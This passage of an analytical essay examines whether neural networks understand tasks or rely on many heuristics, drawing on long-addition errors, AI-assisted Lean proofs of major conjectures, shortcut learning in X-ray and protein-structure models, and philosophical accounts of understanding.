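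Two kinds of mistake explain most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 could become 555,555 + 1,234,560, which is 1,790,115, so an answer that begins 179011 would count. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from one that totals 10, where the total includes any carry from the right. Together they account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly made carry errors, while the other two mostly misaligned the numbers.

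The misalignments partly reflect how models split numbers into tokens. GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. It was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so it got some longer sums right more often than shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to group digits the same way, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which receive digits one at a time, most often shifted it by one.

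An answer counted as a misalignment only if at least its first six digits matched the shifted sum, which would hardly ever happen by chance. In these cases the model added correctly but used the wrong numbers because it lost track of place value. These errors are therefore only weak evidence that the model has no procedure for adding.

### Slips in carrying

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of the carry errors. Suppose a sum has *n* borderline columns, those that total 9 or 10, and the network makes an error at each one independently with probability *p*. If it makes no other mistakes, its chance of a correct answer is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for answering *n* random test questions correctly in a row.

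About one column in five is borderline, so a typical 75-digit sum has 15 of them. If the network handles the carry correctly in 98% of borderline columns (*p* = 2%), it gets 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%, of such sums right. It gets about 92% right at 20 digits, with four borderline columns, and 67% at 100 digits, with 20.

To test the model, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns and set *p* to match each network's overall error rate. They looked at where the first carry error fell, reading from the left. If errors are independent, the chance of exactly *i* correct borderline carries before the first error is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. The real errors followed this pattern closely for some networks, especially Gemma 3 27B, and less closely for others. Because *n* was always 15, the test shows how errors are distributed along a sum but doesn't directly check how accuracy falls as *n*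 grows.

Independent errors look like unreliable execution of a known rule. A network that had no rule for borderline carries and guessed at all 15 would get only about one sum in 33,000 right. But a fixed heuristic could produce nearly the same statistics. For example, a network that used the short look-ahead described earlier, extended to two columns, would go wrong only if the digits in both columns add up to 9 and a carry arrives from beyond them. In random sums this happens at about 2.6% of borderline columns. The network would therefore get roughly two-thirds of the selected sums right, and its errors would look random because the digits are random.

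This imaginary network would never make an error at the rightmost borderline column. It fails only when there are two columns of 9 in a row, and the second would then be a borderline column further right. Several of the real networks also made fewer errors at the rightmost borderline column. Bie and colleagues relate this to a general rise in accuracy on the final digits, but a limited look-ahead would also explain it.

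Sums in which a carry enters a long run of 9s could separate the two explanations, because a model with a limited look-ahead should fail on all of them, while one that slips occasionally should get some right. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models have not learned a reliable way to add and use "error-prone strategies". Their data support the claim that the models are unreliable better than the claim that their strategies are error-prone, because a model with a sound strategy and a 2% slip rate would also be unreliable.

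The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The prompt also told the models not to show their working, although the study does not report whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned in hidden text first. Wrong answers without written working may not mean that a model never learned to carry, since few people who know how to carry could add two 75-digit numbers in their heads.

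### Proofs that a computer has checked

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American reported that the proof shows the equations can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

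Both proofs are written in Lean, a programming language for writing out mathematical arguments in full. A small program called the kernel checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, and Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) counts about 819,000 theorems and lemmas (intermediate results) in it. A rival project on the fluid equations also used Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

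The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the hypothesis as Lean's standard library states it, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of them, explains in *Riemann con leche* that the need for such checkers had become more pressing because AI models had got very good at finding bugs in software like Lean's kernel.

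The kernel accepts any valid proof, regardless of how it was found. Block's conversation machine could print a valid proof if its programmers had stored one, so correctness alone doesn't show what procedure produced a proof. The discovery provides more evidence because nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude had no finished proof to retrieve. Trying steps blindly would not have worked either, since even ten options at each of 100 steps make 10^100 possible sequences. Claude and Alpöge therefore had some way of picking promising steps, whatever it was.

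The discovery does not show whether Claude's part in those choices came from a few general principles or from a very large number of heuristics. The obvious compact algorithm for finding proofs is to list every possible proof in order of length and check each one. This would eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but it would take far too long for a hard theorem. Skill at finding proofs is therefore largely knowing where to look, and heuristics may be a good way to do that.

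In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares the proof's discovery to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on searching further ahead than a person could. Zador automatically sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was broader than the other four, three of which were the work of people. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined different fields. The finished proof does not show whether this breadth came from a search through a vast literature, as Zador suggests, or from a grasp of how the fields connect, which is closer to what Kvanvig and Grimm mean by understanding.

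Alpöge's account of the work is more specific and credits Claude with the decisive idea. Maier explains that the argument descends from Stepanov's method for proving a related hypothesis, which uses polynomials whose zeros are repeated many times. Repeated zeros have no obvious counterpart among whole numbers, and the idea Alpöge credits to Claude was to imitate them with a long chain of "theta lifts", a construction from another part of number theory. Adapting a method to a setting where it doesn't obviously apply is the kind of ability Hills has in mind. Still, this is one episode from about six weeks of joint work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement, in which he says he had already guided the search to the right situation.

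A network can also be less reliable if a checker tests its work. Suppose a model wrote all 819,000 theorems and lemmas without any checking and had a one in 100,000 chance of getting each one wrong. The formula for carry errors gives it about a 0.03% chance of a flawless proof. With a checker that rejects each bad attempt, a model that fails 10% of the time can try again, and needs about 910,000 attempts in all. Nobody checked the long sums this way, which is one reason the same error rate could ruin a sum but do little harm to a proof.

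### What mathematicians want from a proof

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. It accepts that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. But it describes solving problems as only a tool and a proxy for the main goal of conceptual understanding, according to the Chinese translation in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026). Famous problems used to mark progress because anyone who solved one had usually found a new idea that others could simplify, teach and use. The medallists fear that companies competing to solve problems quickly will produce more solutions without advancing conceptual understanding.

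The declaration is about the aims of mathematics and the people who practise it, and does not claim that AI systems fail to understand their proofs. Even if Claude understood the Riemann proof completely, the medallists' complaint would stand until mathematicians understood it too. A clear, fruitful proof would largely answer the complaint, even if the system that produced it understood nothing.

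De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. So a proof was good evidence of understanding, much as exam answers are. Whether it is equally good evidence when a model finds the proof depends on whether models must also grasp those ideas, which is the question in dispute. They also argue that a proof should be intelligible and shareable, so that other mathematicians can check it themselves instead of trusting someone's word.

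The Riemann proof does not yet meet that standard. According to Maier, nobody could explain it from end to end in the days after its release, including Alpöge. The version in ordinary prose is about 60,000 pages long, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. (Alpöge had first given the length as more than 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke.)

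The page count is poor evidence about how compactly Claude represented the argument, because a careless write-up can be long even if the idea behind it is short. Alpöge expects others to shorten the argument greatly and suspects that most of it is unnecessary. The length matters because, on accounts of understanding as compression, such as Wilkenfeld's, a long argument looks like a sign of poor understanding. Zador argues that a theory feels like understanding only when it is small enough to run in one's head.

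Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but thinks their objections will become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. If mathematicians can still understand that result as a community, they could in time understand a proof by AI in the same way.

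### Shortcuts in X-rays and protein models

Most scientific uses of AI have nothing like a proof checker, which rejects a wrong step however persuasive it looks, so a shortcut can go unnoticed until someone tests for it. An early example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, trained networks of this kind and measured how often they scored a random image from an infected patient above one from an uninfected patient, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was more than 99% on new images from the sources the networks had trained on, but less than 80% on images from other hospitals.

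Many of the training images of infected patients came from different sources than the images of uninfected ones, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. The researchers found that the networks relied partly on the marks hospital staff add to X-rays to show left and right, and on the position of the patient's shoulders. When they moved such marks from one image to another, the networks' scores changed. Testing on other hospitals' images revealed a failure, as HANS did for word overlap, and altering the images helped identify its cause.

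In *Investigating Whether Deep Learning Models for Co-folding Learn the Physics of Protein-Ligand Interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tried a similar approach on four networks, including AlphaFold 3, that predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together. One protein was an enzyme with a pocket that holds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids that line the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds ATP in place. All four networks still put ATP in the pocket. When they instead used a bulky amino acid that should fill the pocket, the predictions still tended to favour the old position, and some had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

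The networks seem to have matched the altered proteins to a familiar type and put ATP where it usually binds in that type. This heuristic works well for natural proteins but gives the wrong answer for these altered ones. The test is somewhat harsh, because such networks learn from structures in which the molecule does bind, so they have had little opportunity to learn what a failure to bind looks like. They also output a position for the molecule whether or not it would stay there. But a chemist who wants to know whether a new drug will bind needs predictions that can identify such failures.

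### Hidden training data, outside tools and selected cases

DeGrave and colleagues could trace the shortcut to its source because they had the training images. People who use a commercial language model rarely have its training data, so they can't tell whether a question that seems new to them was new to the model. This problem applies even to the mathematical discoveries. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes proof after learning that he and Alpöge had used a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. Whether the allegation is true doesn't affect the proof, but it does affect how much of the idea to credit to the model.

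A second difficulty is that a network may not be doing the work itself. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers, and its accuracy stayed high at every length. It made its few mistakes by not using the program or by miscopying the result. Someone who saw only the answers might conclude that Gemini had learned to add 100-digit numbers, when it had learned to use a program to add them. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the system S that gets these sums right is a model plus a programming language, and the system that proved the Riemann hypothesis was a model, a mathematician and a proof checker.

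The examples that reach the public are also far from a random sample. People share a chatbot's mistakes in simple arithmetic because they are funny, but rarely share the millions of sums it gets right. Lists of solved problems leave out the ones that a system tried and failed to solve. Anthropic did describe one failed attempt, by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, because it yielded a smaller new theorem.

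This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis than to most successes. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that after earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But people had for decades named the Riemann hypothesis as the sign to watch for. That makes it a fairer test than a problem that became prominent only after a model had solved it, though it is still a single problem. Bie and colleagues could avoid selection altogether by drawing their sums at random, but nobody can sample open problems in mathematics this way because there is no complete list of them.

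## Can many heuristics together amount to understanding?

Researchers can agree about what a network's neurons do and still disagree about whether the network understands its task. Even if every arithmetic neuron in Llama followed a partial rule, that would not settle the philosophical question of whether many such rules, working together, could amount to understanding addition. There are four main answers.

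### No understanding without unification

Those who answer no can start from accounts of understanding as unification or as a grasp of connections. By definition, no single rule governs the parts of a bag of heuristics, so a bag might produce every right answer and still contain nothing that connects one answer with another. Adding a heuristic for each remaining kind of error can always make the bag more accurate, but it doesn't supply that connection.

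The lack of connection between heuristics matters when the task changes. Someone who understands column addition can learn to add in base 8 by changing one step, carrying when a column reaches eight instead of ten. A network with separate neurons for results between 150 and 180, results with a tens digit of 6, and so on would need a new version of each neuron.

Queloz argues in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* that people who use AI models need the models to be systematic in a stronger sense than being able to recombine familiar concepts. He and Beckmann quote Einstein's remark that science aims to derive as many facts as possible from as few hypotheses as possible, and they regard this drive for fewer principles as a mark of mature understanding.

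Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a sceptical argument that fits this view. Sceptics think language models mostly interpolate, doing well on cases close to their training examples and badly on cases far from them. As evidence, sceptics cite models that could solve advanced mathematical problems but failed on variations of old trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

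Many heuristics together fall short of understanding only if no common rule underlies them, and the absence of such a rule is hard to establish. In the pizza networks, each circle's vote can be wrong, but one short formula generates all the votes. Nobody has yet ruled out a similar formula behind the heuristics in Llama.

### Understanding by degrees

Chen and colleagues take it as common sense that understanding comes in degrees, since a person can grasp more or fewer of the connections within a subject. If so, a collection of heuristics could gain understanding gradually, as its parts serve more tasks and combine in new ways. Llama already uses many of the same neurons for a sum whether it is written in symbols, code or words.

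Twenty yes-or-no rules can together distinguish more than a million situations (2^20), most of which a network may never have encountered in training. But it matters how the rules are combined. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and a network has a separate heuristic for each switch that votes for "on" or "off". If the network only adds the votes, no choice of weights works. Raising the first switch has to favour "on" when the second is down and "off" when the second is up, but a vote based on the first switch alone pushes the total the same way in both cases. A later rule that takes both switches as input and checks whether they differ solves the problem.

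The case for understanding by degrees is therefore strongest for networks whose rules use one another's results. Such a network is not strictly a bag of heuristics, because it does more than add up the outputs of separate rules.

Millière and Buckner describe a network that seems to have moved along this scale. Researchers trained a transformer to trace variables through short programs. Given "a = 7, b = a, c = b", for example, it should output 7 for c. Early in training, the network relied on shallow heuristics tied to particular content. Later it developed a general mechanism in which attention heads pass values between positions in the same way, regardless of the variables or values. The philosopher Nicholas Shea treats whether a computation depends on content as a basic distinction between kinds of computation, and Millière and Buckner think this distinction may separate reasoning from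 mere association.

The example would support the gradual view more strongly if the early heuristics became parts of the later mechanism. If the mechanism replaced them, as the clock procedure replaced memorised sums, someone who thinks understanding requires unification can say that understanding began with the replacement.

Researchers can also estimate how widely a model shares its parts across inputs. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a study by Merullo and colleagues, who measured how much a model's error rises, averaged over many inputs, when its parameters change slightly. Changing parameters that the model uses on many inputs has a large average effect, while changing those it uses only occasionally has almost none. When the researchers removed the occasionally used components, the model got worse at reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept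 its ability to reason logically and to answer questions from a passage it was given.

### Parallel mechanisms

Those results suggest that one model can contain both general mechanisms and a large store of special cases. Beckmann and Queloz call this "parallel mechanisms". A language model has so much capacity for memorising that training does little to limit how many mechanisms it develops for a task, and several usually run at once. When a Claude model completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to words such as "plays" and "sport" and raises the likelihood of sports in general, including football. Another responds to the name, raising the likelihood of basketball and suppressing the alternatives.

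Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone, with no central control. They therefore ask which mechanisms a model uses for a particular task, rather than whether language models as a class understand. Cases are difficult when a principled circuit and simple heuristics produce an answer together.

Researchers found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of a syllogism correctly, whatever the syllogism is about. But the models were less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions" than a similar argument about apples and fruit, even though the conclusion follows in both cases (given that there are apples). Other mechanisms, which respond to whether statements are plausible, had outweighed the logical circuit.

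Beckmann and Queloz argue that success on many tasks does not show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many heuristics. Even if researchers find a principled circuit, other mechanisms may override it on the next input. They conclude that a model's understanding cannot justify the kind of trust people place in a mind that relies on fewer principles.

That conclusion may be too strong if trust only means expecting a right answer. If five mechanisms are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if all five respond to whether a conclusion sounds plausible, they will be wrong on the same questions, and their agreement adds no evidence.

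Judging task by task also requires a way to tell where one task ends and another begins. If a model uses different mechanisms for short and long sums, a single verdict about "addition" could be right for one and wrong for the other.

### Comprehension built from uncomprehending parts

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that comprehension is an effect of many competences, not their source. In remarks published by Big Think, he says people have this backwards. They send their children to university to acquire comprehension because they think competence comes from it, and they look down on drill and practice as producing mere competence. Dennett credits his idea to Darwin, who explained how natural selection could produce complex creatures without any understanding, and to Turing, whose work led to the computer. The Economist's *How humans became intelligent* explains his slogan, "competence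 without comprehension", using the example of computers, which can calculate without understanding arithmetic.

The school method of addition has a similar structure. It consists of a memorised table of 100 single-digit sums, a rule for carrying, and an instruction to move one column left and repeat. Using the table is only retrieval, and the carrying rule can't add numbers without it, but together the three parts give the right answer to every sum.

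If Dennett is right, the simplicity of each neuron doesn't show that a network lacks understanding, since the neurons in a mathematician's brain don't understand mathematics either. His argument doesn't show that any particular network understands, because a crate of pocket calculators is also made of competent parts that comprehend nothing. Whether a system understands must therefore depend on how its parts are organised. A philosopher who thinks understanding requires unification can accept all this, because the three parts of the school method together unify every sum, even though one of them is a lookup table.

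### How people add and guess

If understanding a task required one unified procedure, many people would not count as understanding what they do. In the 1980s, the psychologist Robert Siegler timed young children as they added small numbers and asked after each sum how they had worked it out. According to an influential theory, children count up from the larger number, solving 2 + 6 by thinking "6, 7, 8". The average times fitted this theory well, but the children reported using the method on only about a third of the sums. On others they remembered the answer, counted from one, split the sum into easier ones or guessed, and the same child often used several methods. The average times had suggested a uniform procedure that few of the children consistently followed. Fitting one formula to a network's behaviour can mislead researchers in the same way.

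Most people would agree that a seven-year-old who switches between counting and remembering answers has some understanding of addition. Defenders of unification can reply that the child grasps why the methods agree. Siegler's later work with Kevin Crowley gives this reply some support. Five-year-olds who did not yet count up from the larger number still judged that method smarter than an invalid one that counted one of the numbers twice. They apparently had some idea of what a method of adding has to achieve, separate from the methods they used.

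Gerd Gigerenzer, another psychologist, argues that simple rules can be better than fuller calculation. One of his examples, take-the-best, is a way to guess which of two cities has more people. It checks the most reliable cue first, such as whether one city is the national capital, and moves to the next cue only if that one doesn't distinguish the cities.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the cues, on 20 prediction problems:

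| Method | Correct on the data used to set it up | Correct on new cases | Average number of cues used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% | 2.4 |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% | 7.7 |

Regression did worse on new cases because it had fitted accidental patterns in the first set of data. So using a heuristic doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding. Someone who understood the problem well might choose a simple rule deliberately when information is scarce and the outcome is uncertain.

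This result does not carry over directly to arithmetic, where an exact rule exists and no shortcut can be more accurate. But the compact algorithm for comparing whole numbers has the same form as take-the-best, since it also stops at the first difference it finds. This method always gives the right answer for numbers, although it can be wrong when used to compare cities.

### Noticing that a shortcut has failed

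Beckmann and Queloz accept that people rely heavily on shortcuts, but they argue that people, unlike neural networks, can override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. For example, someone who thinks 9 is greater than 10 because 9 is the larger digit will usually see the mistake and count the digits instead.

But people do not always notice. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and Millière and Buckner describe a study by Lampinen and colleagues that found the same bias in language models. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer. Chen and colleagues mention Buckner's warning against comparing AI with an idealised picture of people. The right comparison is with how often people notice their own mistakes.

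Correct answers on hard cases would not be enough to show that a network can detect when a heuristic is unreliable. A bag of heuristics can also compare 9 and 10 correctly if the other heuristics together outweigh the first-digit heuristic, which would still favour 9 just as strongly. If the network instead detected that the first-digit heuristic was unreliable here, researchers should find an internal signal that weakens the heuristic, or strengthens the rule, whenever the two conflict.

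Activation patching could test whether the network uses such a signal. Removing the signal should make the network follow the shortcut on 9 and 10 but leave its answer on 300 and 700 unchanged. Copying it into the run on 300 and 700 should make the network switch to the rule, even though the answer stays the same. The strongest evidence would come from a kind of conflict between shortcut and rule that was absent from training, because the network could have learned a separate exception for each kind it had seen.

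Beckmann and Queloz see early signs of self-monitoring in some language-model features, but describe these as isolated checks. By contrast, in the chess network that finds a winning sacrifice but then discards it for a safer move, a heuristic overrides the better calculation.

### The charge of anthropocentric bias

Comparing models with people also risks treating the human way of doing a task as the only way. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms of this bias. One is assuming that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability being tested. The other, "mechanistic chauvinism", is assuming that a model that performs as well as people must lack real competence if it uses a different method.

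Several examples of the first form come from grammar tests. When researchers asked models which of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" was better, the models often did worse than when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The question also required the skill of judging sentences explicitly. In another study, people outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the prompt included a few examples, models did as well as people or better.

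Extra computation can also reveal an ability. One experimental model repeats its internal calculation as many times as researchers choose. It was given a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars but had to get larger jars because something was "too big", and it had to fill in what was too big. It favored "jars" after a few repetitions but correctly switched to "glow sticks" after more, so anyone who saw only the first answer would have underestimated the model.

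Mechanistic chauvinism bears more directly on heuristics. Millière and Rathkopf think a model that adds with a general algorithm unlike the one people use would still be competent at addition. The clock procedure, for instance, should not count against a model just because people don't use cosines to add.

But avoiding anthropocentrism does not require accepting every unusual method. Millière and Rathkopf require a strategy to be robust and general, and they deny that a giant table of sums would make a model competent. A bag of heuristics with large gaps would fail for the same reason. A demand for unification need not be anthropocentric either, since the clock procedure is unified but does not resemble human addition. The charge of anthropocentrism is stronger against someone who insists that a network carry digits as people do on paper, or who expects it to strive for simple explanations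 as scientists do.

Blaming a failure on an extra difficulty also needs evidence, because otherwise a defender of the models could explain away any failure. Language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (the answer is MNQ). Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as a sign that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models of the time did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. This explanation can be tested, because it implies that a model will recover if it gets help with counting.

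Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see human traits where there are none. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a familiar-looking circuit found in a network may contribute little to the network's behaviour. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) found that human-centred language is widespread and growing in research on language models. They question the assumptions behind it, including that researchers should evaluate models on tests made for people. Some strange behaviour may also have no hidden logic. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) draws on how social scientists study unfamiliar cultures and examines when it is fair to call a model's behaviour irrational.

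### Could heuristics be all there is?

A 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is*, proposes that researchers can usefully describe everything a neural network computes as a combination of heuristics. It also suggests that learning more heuristics, and more ways to combine them, may be enough to produce much more powerful systems. On this view, networks may still plan or search, but the post suggests that they use heuristics to do the planning.

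The post defines a heuristic broadly, as any simple, local, interpretable function learned from training data, including a logical operation or a step of arithmetic. By that definition, the multiplications in the clock procedure are heuristics, and so is each step of the school method of addition. The post acknowledges the problem that a large enough bag of heuristics can describe any computation. No observation could count against a hypothesis that flexible.

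The post suggests a more testable version of the hypothesis, in which the heuristics behind any one output must be few and clear enough for people to understand, perhaps with help from AI. The author guesses between a thousand and a million for each pass through a model, but admits the figure is made up. The hypothesis would be in doubt if researchers tried hard and still could not reproduce a model's outputs from any set of that size, or if the functions they needed made no sense individually.

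A stricter version uses "heuristic" to mean a partial rule, and claims that networks only add up the votes of such rules. This version is false for some small networks, such as the one that learned the clock procedure. For large models, three observations would count against it:

- One short rule, fitted to some of the neurons, predicts the values of the others and preserves the model's accuracy on new inputs.
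- Switching off one component damages every kind of problem in a task about equally, as it would if all of them depended on the same step.
- A model learns to handle much longer inputs without adding new parts for the new cases.

A commenter on the post argues that the literal claim already fails for models that write out their reasoning, though the commenter thinks these models still rely heavily on heuristics. A model that writes out its steps can repeat the same step until it finishes, an ability that a bag of heuristics lacks. However, Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right. Some models did better after training on nonsensical steps. So the written steps refute the hypothesis only where researchers have shown that the answer depends on them.

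The post also warns against reading too much into the evidence for its view. Simple heuristics are easier to find inside a network than complicated structures, so researchers would tend to report heuristics more often even if both were common.

### Where a network will fail

The dispute matters in practice because it affects how much people can infer from a test score. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4 scored within the top 10% on the bar exam, which lawyers in the United States must pass. A result that is good evidence of wider ability in a person may not be in a model, as with the concepts that models defined correctly but then misapplied.

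A simple formula shows what can go wrong. If a network meets several kinds of input, its overall accuracy is

accuracy = *q*₁*a*₁ + *q*₂*a*₂ + …

where *q* is the share of inputs of each kind and *a* is the network's accuracy on that kind. Suppose a network's heuristics agree with the correct rule on 95% of test questions, and it gets 99% of those right. On the other 5%, where they conflict, it gets 40% right. Its test score is about 96%. If half the questions it meets in use are of the second kind, its accuracy falls to about 70%.

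A network that applied the correct rule but made random errors on 4% of questions would get the same test score and would stay as accurate in later use. To predict how the network that relies on heuristics will perform, a researcher has to know which inputs make the heuristics fail and how common those inputs will be. Friedman and Duede recommend combining internal methods with severe tests of behaviour in many settings. Internal evidence can suggest where a heuristic should fail, and researchers can then measure how often it does.

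If we know that a network compares whole numbers by their length and first three digits, we can predict that it will have to guess on 5123 and 5127, whether or not we would say that it understands the numbers up to 999.
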